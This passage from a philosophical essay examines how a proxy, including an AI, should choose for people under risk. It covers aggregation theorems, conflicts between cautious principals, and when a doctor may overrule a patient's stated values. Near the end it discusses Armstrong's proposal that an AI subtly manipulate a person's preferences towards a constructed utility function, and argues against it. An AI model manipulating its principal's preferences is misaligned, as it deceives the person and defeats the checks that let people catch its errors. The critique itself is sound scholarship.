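A proxy could instead maximise expected utility whatever the person's attitude to risk. The proxy would then never pay for a gamble and pay again to give it up, and could justify all its decisions by one standard. Health economists often do something like this. They measure how good states of health are without mentioning risk, then compare treatments by the average number of QALYs, so a 10% chance of losing 18 counts as a loss of 1.8. This treats every patient as neutral about risk, which is what Thoma objects to. Using the closest-fitting utility function answers much of her complaint, but requires information about each patient's choices between gambles.

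People don't seem to follow any of these rules consistently when they choose for others. Thoma cites a meta-analysis that found that people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks a proxy may reasonably be more cautious than the patient, because the proxy will feel responsible if things go badly. That explains why a relative might refuse a risky operation, but gives the patient little reason to accept the refusal.

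For a single operation, the case for deferring to the patient's attitude to risk seems strongest when the proxy knows that attitude and the patient endorses it. The sure-loss argument has little force here, because nobody can sell her the operation and then buy it back. It has much more force for an adviser who trades for a client every week.

### Why adding up utilities seems unavoidable

A proxy for many people has to combine their preferences. Harsanyi, whose account of true preferences appeared earlier, wrote two papers on this in 1953 and 1955. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, both build a standard for society out of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of individual choice. The second contains his *aggregation theorem*, which makes three assumptions:

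- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The proxy ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another before the uncertainty is resolved, so does the proxy, and if everyone prefers it, the proxy does too. Economists call this *ex ante Pareto*.

It follows that the proxy must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … .

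The reasoning is short for two people, if every combination of utilities is possible. Let V(x, y) be the proxy's utility when the first person has utility x and the second has y, and set V(0, 0) = 0. Toss a coin. One option gives them (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives them (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails. The first person has an even chance of x either way, and the second has an even chance of y, so both are indifferent. The proxy must be indifferent too, which means that

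½V(x, y) = ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y).

So the total value is the sum of the values for each person. When only the first person's utility is at stake, the proxy has to rank gambles as she does, so V(x, 0) must be a fixed multiple of x.

That last step needs a utility function for each person. If one of the principals is the friend with cyclic preferences, the proxy has to construct one for her before it can compute the sum, and its choice of function may change what it does for everyone else. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so the proxy also has to decide how to compare people. Finally, the theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities, but the farmers in the flooded valley didn't.

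Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles and may not measure welfare. The Cookie Monster's utility function, for example, rises more slowly with each cookie even though every cookie does him the same amount of good.

It is hard to reject the sum in favour of equality without giving up one of the assumptions. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, compares a guaranteed welfare of 3 for each of two people with a coin toss that gives one of them 8 and the other 0. Each person's expected welfare from the coin toss is 4, so both prefer it if they maximise expected welfare. But if the proxy gives the worse-off person three times as much weight as the better-off one, the value of either result of the toss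 is only ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 0 = 2. The guaranteed outcome is worth 3, so the proxy thinks it better however the coin lands. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, concludes that a proxy who favours equality has to choose between Pareto and the usual standard of rationality for its own choices.

### A conflict between two cautious people

If people depart from expected utility theory, even a proxy who cares only about totals has this problem. Suppose a coin decides whether Ann gets 10 units of welfare and Ben gets nothing, or the reverse. The alternative gives each of them 4 for certain. Both square chances, so an even chance counts as a quarter:

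| | Heads | Tails | Worth to each before the toss | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Ann 10, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Sure option | Ann 4, Ben 4 | Ann 4, Ben 4 | 4 | 8 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the sure option. But a proxy who ranks outcomes by their total knows that the coin toss will have a better outcome whichever side comes up. Choosing the sure option would violate *statewise dominance*, the principle that if one option leads to a better outcome in every state of the world, the proxy should choose it.

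Pooling their attitudes to risk doesn't help. Mogensen discusses Pettigrew's proposal to average the risk functions of everyone affected, with extra weight for the cautious, and apply the result to total welfare. But the total here is certain under both options, so the proxy will toss the coin however cautious the pooled function is. This goes against the wishes of both people, whose caution the pooling was meant to respect.

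Mogensen raises this question mainly because of what it implies for future generations. Buchak argued that we should be very cautious when our choices mostly affect future people, since we don't know their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew applied similar caution to total welfare and found that it could favour voluntary human extinction, because survival is a gamble. Mogensen replies that we can't justify such caution as respect for people's attitudes, for the reason Ann and Ben illustrate. It is also unclear how to take each future person's attitude into account separately, since someone who may never exist has no welfare level in some of the outcomes. One natural solution can rank an option lower because it adds a person whose life is worth living.

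### Can a different view of outcomes avoid the conflict?

A proxy who values equality can escape the case of Ann and Ben by judging 4 each to be better than 10 and 0. Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that the problem returns when people's attitudes differ. Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises his dilemma: we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse. To see why, suppose Ann still squares chances but Ben takes them at face value:

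| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Ann 4, Ben 10 | Ann 4, Ben 0 |
| Option 2 | Ann 10, Ben 4 | Ann 0, Ben 4 |

Option 1 gives Ann a welfare of 4 for certain and gives Ben 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Option 2 swaps their positions. Ann prefers option 1 because she would rather have 4 for certain than an even chance of 10. Ben prefers it too, because he values an even chance of 10 at 5. Yet under both options, one person gets 10 and the other 4 on heads, and one gets 4 and the other nothing on tails, so an impartial proxy must find the options equally good however the coin lands. If everyone's welfare under option 1 is reduced by 0.1, Ann and Ben still prefer it, but it is now sure to turn out worse. A concern for equality gives the proxy no reason to choose either option, because the gap between Ann and Ben is the same under both.

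Nebel shows that the conflict can arise even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, if that attitude violates independence. In Mogensen's version, Ann faces the first Allais choice, Ben faces the second, and the same ticket decides both. If Ann gets the safer option and Ben the riskier one, both have what they prefer. If the proxy instead gives Ann the riskier option and Ben the safer one, each has the option they like less. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two prizes are the same under both arrangements, and the only possible difference is who gets which.

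If everyone obeyed expected utility theory, Nebel's conflict would disappear but Blessenohl's would not. Ann could be maximising the expected square root of her welfare. She would then satisfy all the axioms and still take a certain 4 over an even chance of 10 (√4 = 2, while ½√10 ≈ 1.6). In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) argues more generally that expected utility theory alone can't remove the conflict as long as we can measure welfare without looking at people's gambles and reasonable people may be more or less cautious about it.

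Cibinel's own result compares two societies, each with two people. In both, one policy tosses a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets nothing, and the other policy gives each person 5. In the first society, both people like risk, so they prefer the coin toss. Ex ante Pareto then makes the coin toss the better policy, and by dominance it can be better only if at least one of its outcomes is better than 5 each. Its two outcomes differ only in who gets the 10, so both must be better than 5 each. In the second society, both people dislike risk, and the same reasoning shows that 5 each is better than 10 and nothing. The ranking is reversed even though the welfare levels are the same. So a proxy who accepts these principles can't also accept *welfarism*, the view that only people's welfare matters when we rank outcomes.

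Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a similar conflict in judging how well off a single person is. They want a standard that obeys statewise dominance, respects the person's ranking of gambles, and ignores attitudes to risk where there is no risk, but no standard can do all three. Suppose two people agree about every sure outcome but differ in caution, and both face the same gamble. Once the uncertainty is over, they have the same outcome, so by the third principle they are equally well off. This is true in every state, so by dominance they were equally well off before the uncertainty was resolved. The same holds for any other gamble, so their attitudes to risk never matter. But if one of them is indifferent between two gambles and the other isn't, a standard that respects their preferences can't count them as equally well off under both gambles.

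### What each way out costs

If the proxy gives up *unanimous preference*, it can toss the coin for Ann and Ben. It gets a higher total, but can't justify the decision to either of them by what they wanted before the toss. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that a proxy who ignores caution will greatly overestimate how well off a very cautious person is when facing a large risk.

Giving up *statewise dominance* leads to odd judgements about who is better off. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's example, a cautious person has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, which is as good to her as 22,500 for certain. Someone neutral about risk has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000, which is worth 23,000 to him. He is better off by this measure, although she will have the higher income in either state. A government might then pay for a course that made future people less cautious, even though its cost was sure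 to leave them poorer. Once the risk had passed, the government would have good reason to cancel the course. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore consider this the least attractive option.

A proxy that violates dominance may also refuse free information. Nebel imagines that the proxy could learn the true state of the world by turning over a napkin. It would then choose whichever option was better in that state. Everybody may have liked that option less beforehand, so the proxy should not turn the napkin over. Nebel finds this hard to accept. Refusing to look seems less strange in the case of Ann and Ben, who would ask the proxy not to look at the coin. If it looks, it will give everything to the winner, and neither wants to take that chance.

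The proxy could instead let attitudes to risk affect how it ranks outcomes that involve no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber think this is reasonable if we regard caution as a burden, so that of two people with the same income, the more cautious one is worse off. Cibinel objects that if you care only about someone's welfare and know that they are in pain, you should hope that they are in less pain, whatever their attitude to risk. It would be strange to hope that they are in more pain but have a taste for gambling. A proxy could avoid this implication by also ranking outcomes on grounds other than welfare. Cibinel argues that it would then either neglect the value of welfare in an important way or give some people priority because of attitudes that seem irrelevant once the risk is gone.

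The remaining option is to deny that *reasonable people can differ in their caution about welfare*. If Ann and Ben had to be neutral about risk, they would value the coin toss at 5 each and prefer it to the sure 4, so the proxy could satisfy everyone. This makes the theory much simpler, but it counts Ann and Ben's caution as a mistake without showing what they got wrong. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, give some support to the proxy's side of the theory by deriving expected utility for society from statewise dominance and a few other weak assumptions. A proxy who rejects expected utility has to reject one of those assumptions.

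### Why this isn't a money pump

The friend ends up with her original lease and €600 less after the letting agent moves her from flat to flat. Nothing like this happens to Ann or Ben if the proxy chooses the sure option. Their preferences needn't be inconsistent, as the square-root example shows, and nobody makes a series of trades. If the coin would have landed heads, Ann has 6 less than she could have had, but Ben has 4 more. Only their combined total, which nobody receives, is sure to be lower.

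The lower total is a loss to both Ann and Ben if they can share. If the 10 units were money, they could agree beforehand to split the winnings and have 5 each for certain, which both prefer to 4. A proxy who gave them 4 each would then be wasting money. But the winner can't pass on years of life or freedom from pain, and calling the sure option wasteful in those cases assumes that one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

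A proxy can still be money-pumped if it follows unanimous preference before the toss and maximizes the total afterwards. Suppose it starts with the coin toss, and someone charges Ann and Ben 0.5 each to switch to the sure option. Both prefer 3.5 for certain to an even chance of 10, so the proxy pays. The coin lands heads, and the same person charges another 0.5 each to switch back. Ann would then have 9 and Ben −1, a total of 8 instead of 7, so the proxy pays again. Tails would reverse their payoffs. Either way, each ends up 1 unit worse off than if the proxy had kept the coin toss. To avoid this, the proxy must choose one standard before the toss and keep to it afterwards, even if Ann sees heads and asks it to reconsider.

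## When may the proxy overrule what the person said?

A proxy who corrects a principal's answers for bias may do the opposite of what the principal said she wanted. Li and colleagues designed four thought experiments to find out when readers would accept this. In all four, a patient with impaired vision is temporarily unconscious. A treatment has a 90% chance of restoring perfect vision and a 10% chance of blinding her, but it works only if her doctor gives it immediately. The doctor wants only what is best for her and can rely only on survey answers that value impaired vision on the usual scale from 0 for blindness to 1 for perfect vision. The treatment has an expected value of 0.90 on this scale, so the doctor should treat her if her present sight is worth less than that.

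The four cases differ in what the doctor knows:

1. The doctor has the probability equivalents of 10,000 similar patients, which average 0.91, but no answer from this patient.
2. The doctor also has the same people's certainty equivalents, which put impaired vision at only 0.85.
3. The doctor has both sets of answers and also knows that the patient's own probability equivalent is 0.91.
4. The doctor knows only the patient's own 0.91.

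Li and colleagues expect most readers to leave her untreated in the first case, because 0.91 is the best available estimate. In the second case the two methods ought to agree, so at least one of their estimates, 0.91 and 0.85, is wrong. If the true figure is halfway between them, at 0.88, the doctor should treat her. Treating her is worse by 0.01 if 0.91 is right, but leaving her untreated is worse by 0.05 if 0.85 is right, so treatment is the better choice whenever 0.85 has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Li and colleagues expect readers to disagree about the third case, and to leave her untreated in the fourth because the data don't conflict.

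If the doctor declines to decide, the patient keeps her impaired vision and loses her only chance of a cure, exactly as if the doctor had decided against treatment. The doctor is just as responsible for that result. Some readers object that nobody should make such a decision on such poor data, but the doctor can't get better data in time. Li and colleagues suggest that declining could even be called paternalistic, since it puts the doctor's wish to stay uninvolved ahead of the patient's interests.

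### Why treat her in all four cases?

Li and colleagues would correct her answers every time. They think the conflict in the second case is only a symptom of a bias that affects people's answers even if nobody asks the second question. In the comparisons they cite, probability equivalents have always come out higher than certainty equivalents, and Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that most of the distortion lies in the probability equivalents. The figure of 0.91 is therefore probably too high in the first and fourth cases too. Li and colleagues compare an analyst who assumes there is no bias because the data show none to a doctor who rules out a disease without testing for it.

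This argument doesn't depend on expected utility theory. It needs only transitivity and *stochastic dominance*, the principle that a higher chance of the better outcome is preferable to a lower one. Even so, people who accept both principles can take several positions:

| Position | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only if they conflict, and never overrule her own | Leave | Treat | Leave | Leave |
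| Correct for conflicts in the present data, but not for those in earlier research | Leave | Treat | Treat | Leave |
| Correct other people's answers, but follow hers | Treat | Treat | Leave | Leave |
| Overrule her answer only if similar patients' answers conflict | Treat | Treat | Treat | Leave |
| Correct for known biases in every case | Treat | Treat | Treat | Treat |

The third row appeals to people who give special weight to a patient's own word. It also suits *asymmetric paternalists*, who want to avoid harming anyone whose answers are already rational, even if a correction would help most people. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule would probably lead to the first row.

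Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *nudges*, such as putting the fruit at the front of the cafeteria, don't help here because they leave the final choice to the person, and this patient can't make it.

### How much can other people's biases show about her?

The fourth case is the hardest for Li and colleagues, because the doctor would be using evidence about strangers to overrule the only thing the patient has said. Suppose half of all patients answer without bias and the other half overstate the value of their sight by 0.12, which makes the average overstatement 0.06. If the patient's answer doesn't show which group she is in, treating her is equally likely to lose 0.01 or gain 0.11, for an average gain of 0.05. On these numbers, evidence about other people outweighs her statement. She could be an exception, but to justify leaving her untreated, the doctor would have to be about 92% sure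 that she was one of the unbiased patients.

Whether the doctor should overrule her depends on how close her answer is to the threshold. With Tversky and Kahneman's median figure for loss aversion, and no correction for probability weighting, the doctor would overrule any answer between 0.90 and about 0.95. If she had said 0.99, the corrected value would be about 0.98, and the doctor should follow her.

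It also depends on the doctor knowing about all the biases that matter. If the patient lost some of her sight only recently, her answer may be too low. If she would value her reduced sight at 0.98 after living with it for a year, and the doctor gives priority to those later values, treating her makes her worse off by 0.08. A doctor who corrects for loss aversion but overlooks this bias may end up with a less accurate value than the one she gave.

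Another reason to hesitate is that the patient's probability-equivalent question was almost exactly the decision the doctor now faces, and she answered that she would want at least a 91% chance of success. A certainty-equivalent question is further from the actual choice. Li and colleagues would reply that loss aversion inflates probability equivalents. But the patient does have some sight to lose, so her aversion to losing it doesn't come only from the survey's wording. Whether the doctor should correct for this aversion depends on whether it's a mistake or part of what she wants.

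### Correcting means and correcting ends

Many economists would accept *means paternalism*, which helps people reach their own goals, but not *ends paternalism*, which replaces those goals. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives a satellite navigation device as an example of means paternalism, because it helps drivers get to a destination they have chosen.

If the patient refused treatment because she wrongly thought the risk of blindness was 30%, a doctor who overruled her would be correcting her choice of means. If she knew the risk and cared above all about keeping the sight she had, the doctor would be overriding one of her ends. Her answer of 0.91 fits either explanation. Thoma therefore objected that the corrective procedure can remove caution that a person may reasonably have.

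The distinction between means and ends also depends on how we describe a person's goals. Sunstein discusses Douglas Bernheim's example of a woman who wants an apple but picks a box that contains a pear. Giving her the other box seems to correct only her means. But perhaps she wants the apple because she wants a good snack, and a good snack because she wants a good afternoon. If we keep going, we eventually reach the goal of a good life, and everything else becomes a means to it. A doctor could then override a patient's views about blindness, family or religion and still claim to respect her ends. To prevent this, the proxy has to settle what counts as the patient's ends before considering whether to overrule her, preferably in terms she has used herself.

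Sunstein proposes a presumption that people are the best judges of what is good for them, insofar as they are well informed and sufficiently free of biases. Even then, he would let regulators set the presumption aside if a choice clearly made someone's life worse. This doesn't settle the fourth case, because the presumption applies to her answer only if her loss aversion isn't a bias.

### Which answer is the mistake?

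Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, doubts that an outsider can usually tell whether an inconsistent choice is a mistake. He discusses *preference reversals*, in which people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet when they value the two separately. When the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein explained the conflict to people who had answered this way, most didn't want to change their answers. Oliver also mentions pensioners who regret not having saved more. They may have forgotten how much they enjoyed spending the money when they were young, though economists often conclude that spending it was a mistake.

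He makes an exception for people who misunderstand what they are choosing, such as a British shop that orders shoes without realising that the manufacturer uses American sizes. Otherwise, he thinks both answers may be right for the context in which the person gave them. He notes that preference reversals mostly go in one direction, whereas confusion would produce errors in both. This argument is weak, because a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high also errs in one direction. Lichtenstein's interviews are better evidence for his view, although later research found fewer reversals in some settings where people received financial feedback.

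The doctor can still decide in the second case despite Oliver's doubt, because the doctor only needs to know that 0.85 has more than a one-in-six chance of being right, not which of the two figures is wrong. Oliver's doubt matters more in the fourth case. There the doctor would have to assume that the patient would also have given a lower figure if asked the second question, and then prefer this imagined answer to the one she gave. If she were awake, she might stand by both answers and still refuse the treatment.

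### Autonomy and abuse

John Stuart Mill argued that people know far more about their own good than anyone else does, and that outsiders have to rely on general presumptions that may be false or not fit the individual. A doctor who overrules the patient in the fourth case relies on such a presumption. But Mill's argument depends on who knows best, and a general presumption about loss aversion could predict what is good for her better than her own answer does.

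The objection from autonomy applies even when the outsider knows best. Sunstein quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about people's dignity, their sense of their own worth as choosers, when others manipulate their choices for their own good. Bernheim similarly gives priority to his own views about his life because it is his life. Li and colleagues set autonomy aside too quickly. Their reason is that nobody can communicate with the patient, but people can make decisions in advance. If she had signed a statement refusing any treatment with less than a 91% chance of success, losing consciousness wouldn't cancel that choice. A survey answer has less authority, because she was describing how much she valued her sight, probably without knowing that a doctor might act on the figure. The doctor can reasonably weigh that answer against other evidence.

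In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden suggests a further test. If a policy is meant to correct people's errors, those people should agree that they are errors. Most customers would admit that they don't read all the small print in insurance contracts, so they have reason to welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses stand out. Car buyers may not agree that they pay too little attention to fuel costs. If they don't, Sugden thinks nobody can justify fuel-economy rules to them as a correction.

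A clinic that asks patients about their sight could apply this test by explaining that people usually give higher figures for this kind of question than for others, and asking each patient whether she would want a doctor to allow for that. If the patient had said yes, treating her in the fourth case would follow her wishes, but if she had said no, the doctor would have a strong reason not to treat her.

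Li and colleagues mention the risk that decision-makers will abuse their power, but leave it out of the thought experiments for simplicity. In practice it could be serious. Depending on how much loss aversion the doctor assumes, from none to Tversky and Kahneman's median, the patient's 0.91 can stand for any value from 0.91 down to 0.82. Without lying about the evidence, a surgeon paid for each operation could defend operating at any success rate above 82%, and an insurer that wanted to save money could defend refusing to pay at any rate below 91%. A hospital could reduce this risk by having someone with no financial interest set the correction in advance and applying it to every patient.

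### Keeping options open

If outsiders can't be trusted to correct people's preferences, they could aim to give people more options instead. Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, proposed judging economic arrangements by how much opportunity people have to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they choose. This doesn't require anyone's preferences to be coherent. Sugden compares valuing opportunity to choosing a pension at thirty. A person can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether at seventy she will want a world cruise, care for dementia or a home for stray dogs. The comparison relies on the attitude of Sugden's ideal "responsible agent", described in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, who regards the preferences she will later act on as her own, even if she can't predict them and wouldn't now approve of them.

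Not everyone has this attitude. Someone struggling with alcohol may want fewer options, and a competitive market will tend to sell her both a way to restrict herself and a way to escape the restriction. Sugden accepts that his criterion may need amending for such cases, but thinks they are exceptional. In *Taking psychology seriously*, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo call the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, partly because people also value a sense of competence and control over their lives. Sugden replies that people can pursue this with the options they have, for example by taking a more interesting job for less pay.

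When the principal can't choose, the criterion still gives the proxy a reason to avoid closing off choices. If the friend could leave flat C at a month's notice but would be tied to D or E for a year, the proxy could rent C and let her decide when she gets home. If the patient's treatment could wait until she woke up, the doctor should wait.

But her treatment can't wait, and either course may remove some of her options. Perfect vision would leave her with the most options and blindness with the fewest, so the criterion ranks the three outcomes. But to compare the gamble with her present sight, the doctor also has to know how much the extra options are worth to her. That again raises the question of whether the right figure is 0.91 or 0.85.

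### Following the standards of a role

A proxy might instead do what a good doctor, trustee or assistant would do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They think preferences are a poor target because people's preferences drift, change deliberately, and adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. The later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones, so the system can't choose between them on that basis alone.

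They argue that developers already do this to some extent. The people who rate a language model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which answer they would personally enjoy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe what a good human assistant would do as a model for a general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that a preference expressed in one setting holds in another. When someone faces a hard choice, the assistant helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It may put her deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and may refuse to help her harm other people.

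This works well for someone deciding for herself, but an unconscious patient can't use information. The standard therefore needs a further rule for emergencies, and any row of the table could serve as that rule. Appealing to the doctor's role doesn't show which row is right, but it lets people argue about the rule before anyone needs it and lets a patient who dislikes it leave different instructions. This approach disadvantages patients with unusual values who leave no instructions, because they will get what the rule prescribes for everyone.

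The friend's proxy could also disclose any commission, keep a record of refused offers, and never pay twice to reach the same flat, all without constructing a utility function. These standards would stop the letting agent's scheme, but they wouldn't determine which flat to rent.

### Steering the person towards the function

Armstrong expects that people who are awake may also reject the function a proxy constructs for them. He thinks that if an AI told someone what she truly preferred, she would probably answer that no machine was going to tell her that, and that her true preferences were slightly different. He considers involving her in building the function so that she is more willing to accept it. He also suggests that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it.

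He has a point that if she would reject any function just because a machine produced it, her rejection is no evidence that this one is wrong. The AI also can't avoid influencing her, just as the cafeteria director can't avoid putting some food at the front of the counter.

But Armstrong wants only a function that is good enough, which weakens the case for steering. With the earlier weights of 3 for size and 2 for each of the other criteria, flat E came first. Suppose the friend insists that size should count for only 2.5. E still wins, with 0.5 against 0 for D and −0.5 for C, so the proxy can accept her weight without changing the choice. If she insists on 1.5, C wins, and her objection may have revealed a real error. Steering is therefore unnecessary when the disagreement is too small to change the choice, and when it is larger, steering may remove the evidence that the function was wrong.

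It would also make later checks useless. If the AI has changed what she wants, her agreement no longer shows that it had understood her. The risk is greater if the AI keeps revising the function from her reactions, as Armstrong suggests it might. It could then steer her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, like the child who asked the parent whose answer was easier to satisfy.

Most people also don't want to be manipulated, and an accurate function would include that wish. Armstrong expects people's other preferences to stop an AI from rewriting them by force. It's hard to see why the same preferences would allow it to rewrite them subtly. If the friend found out, she would have good reason to distrust everything else the AI had told her about herself.

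Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets a person's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating her, but concede that it's hard to say in general which changes are legitimate. One partial test is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. A proxy would pass this test by showing the friend how her three answers conflict and explaining why the function favours E. The proxy would probably fail if it waited until she had spent a weekend in a cramped hotel room to ask how much she cared about size.
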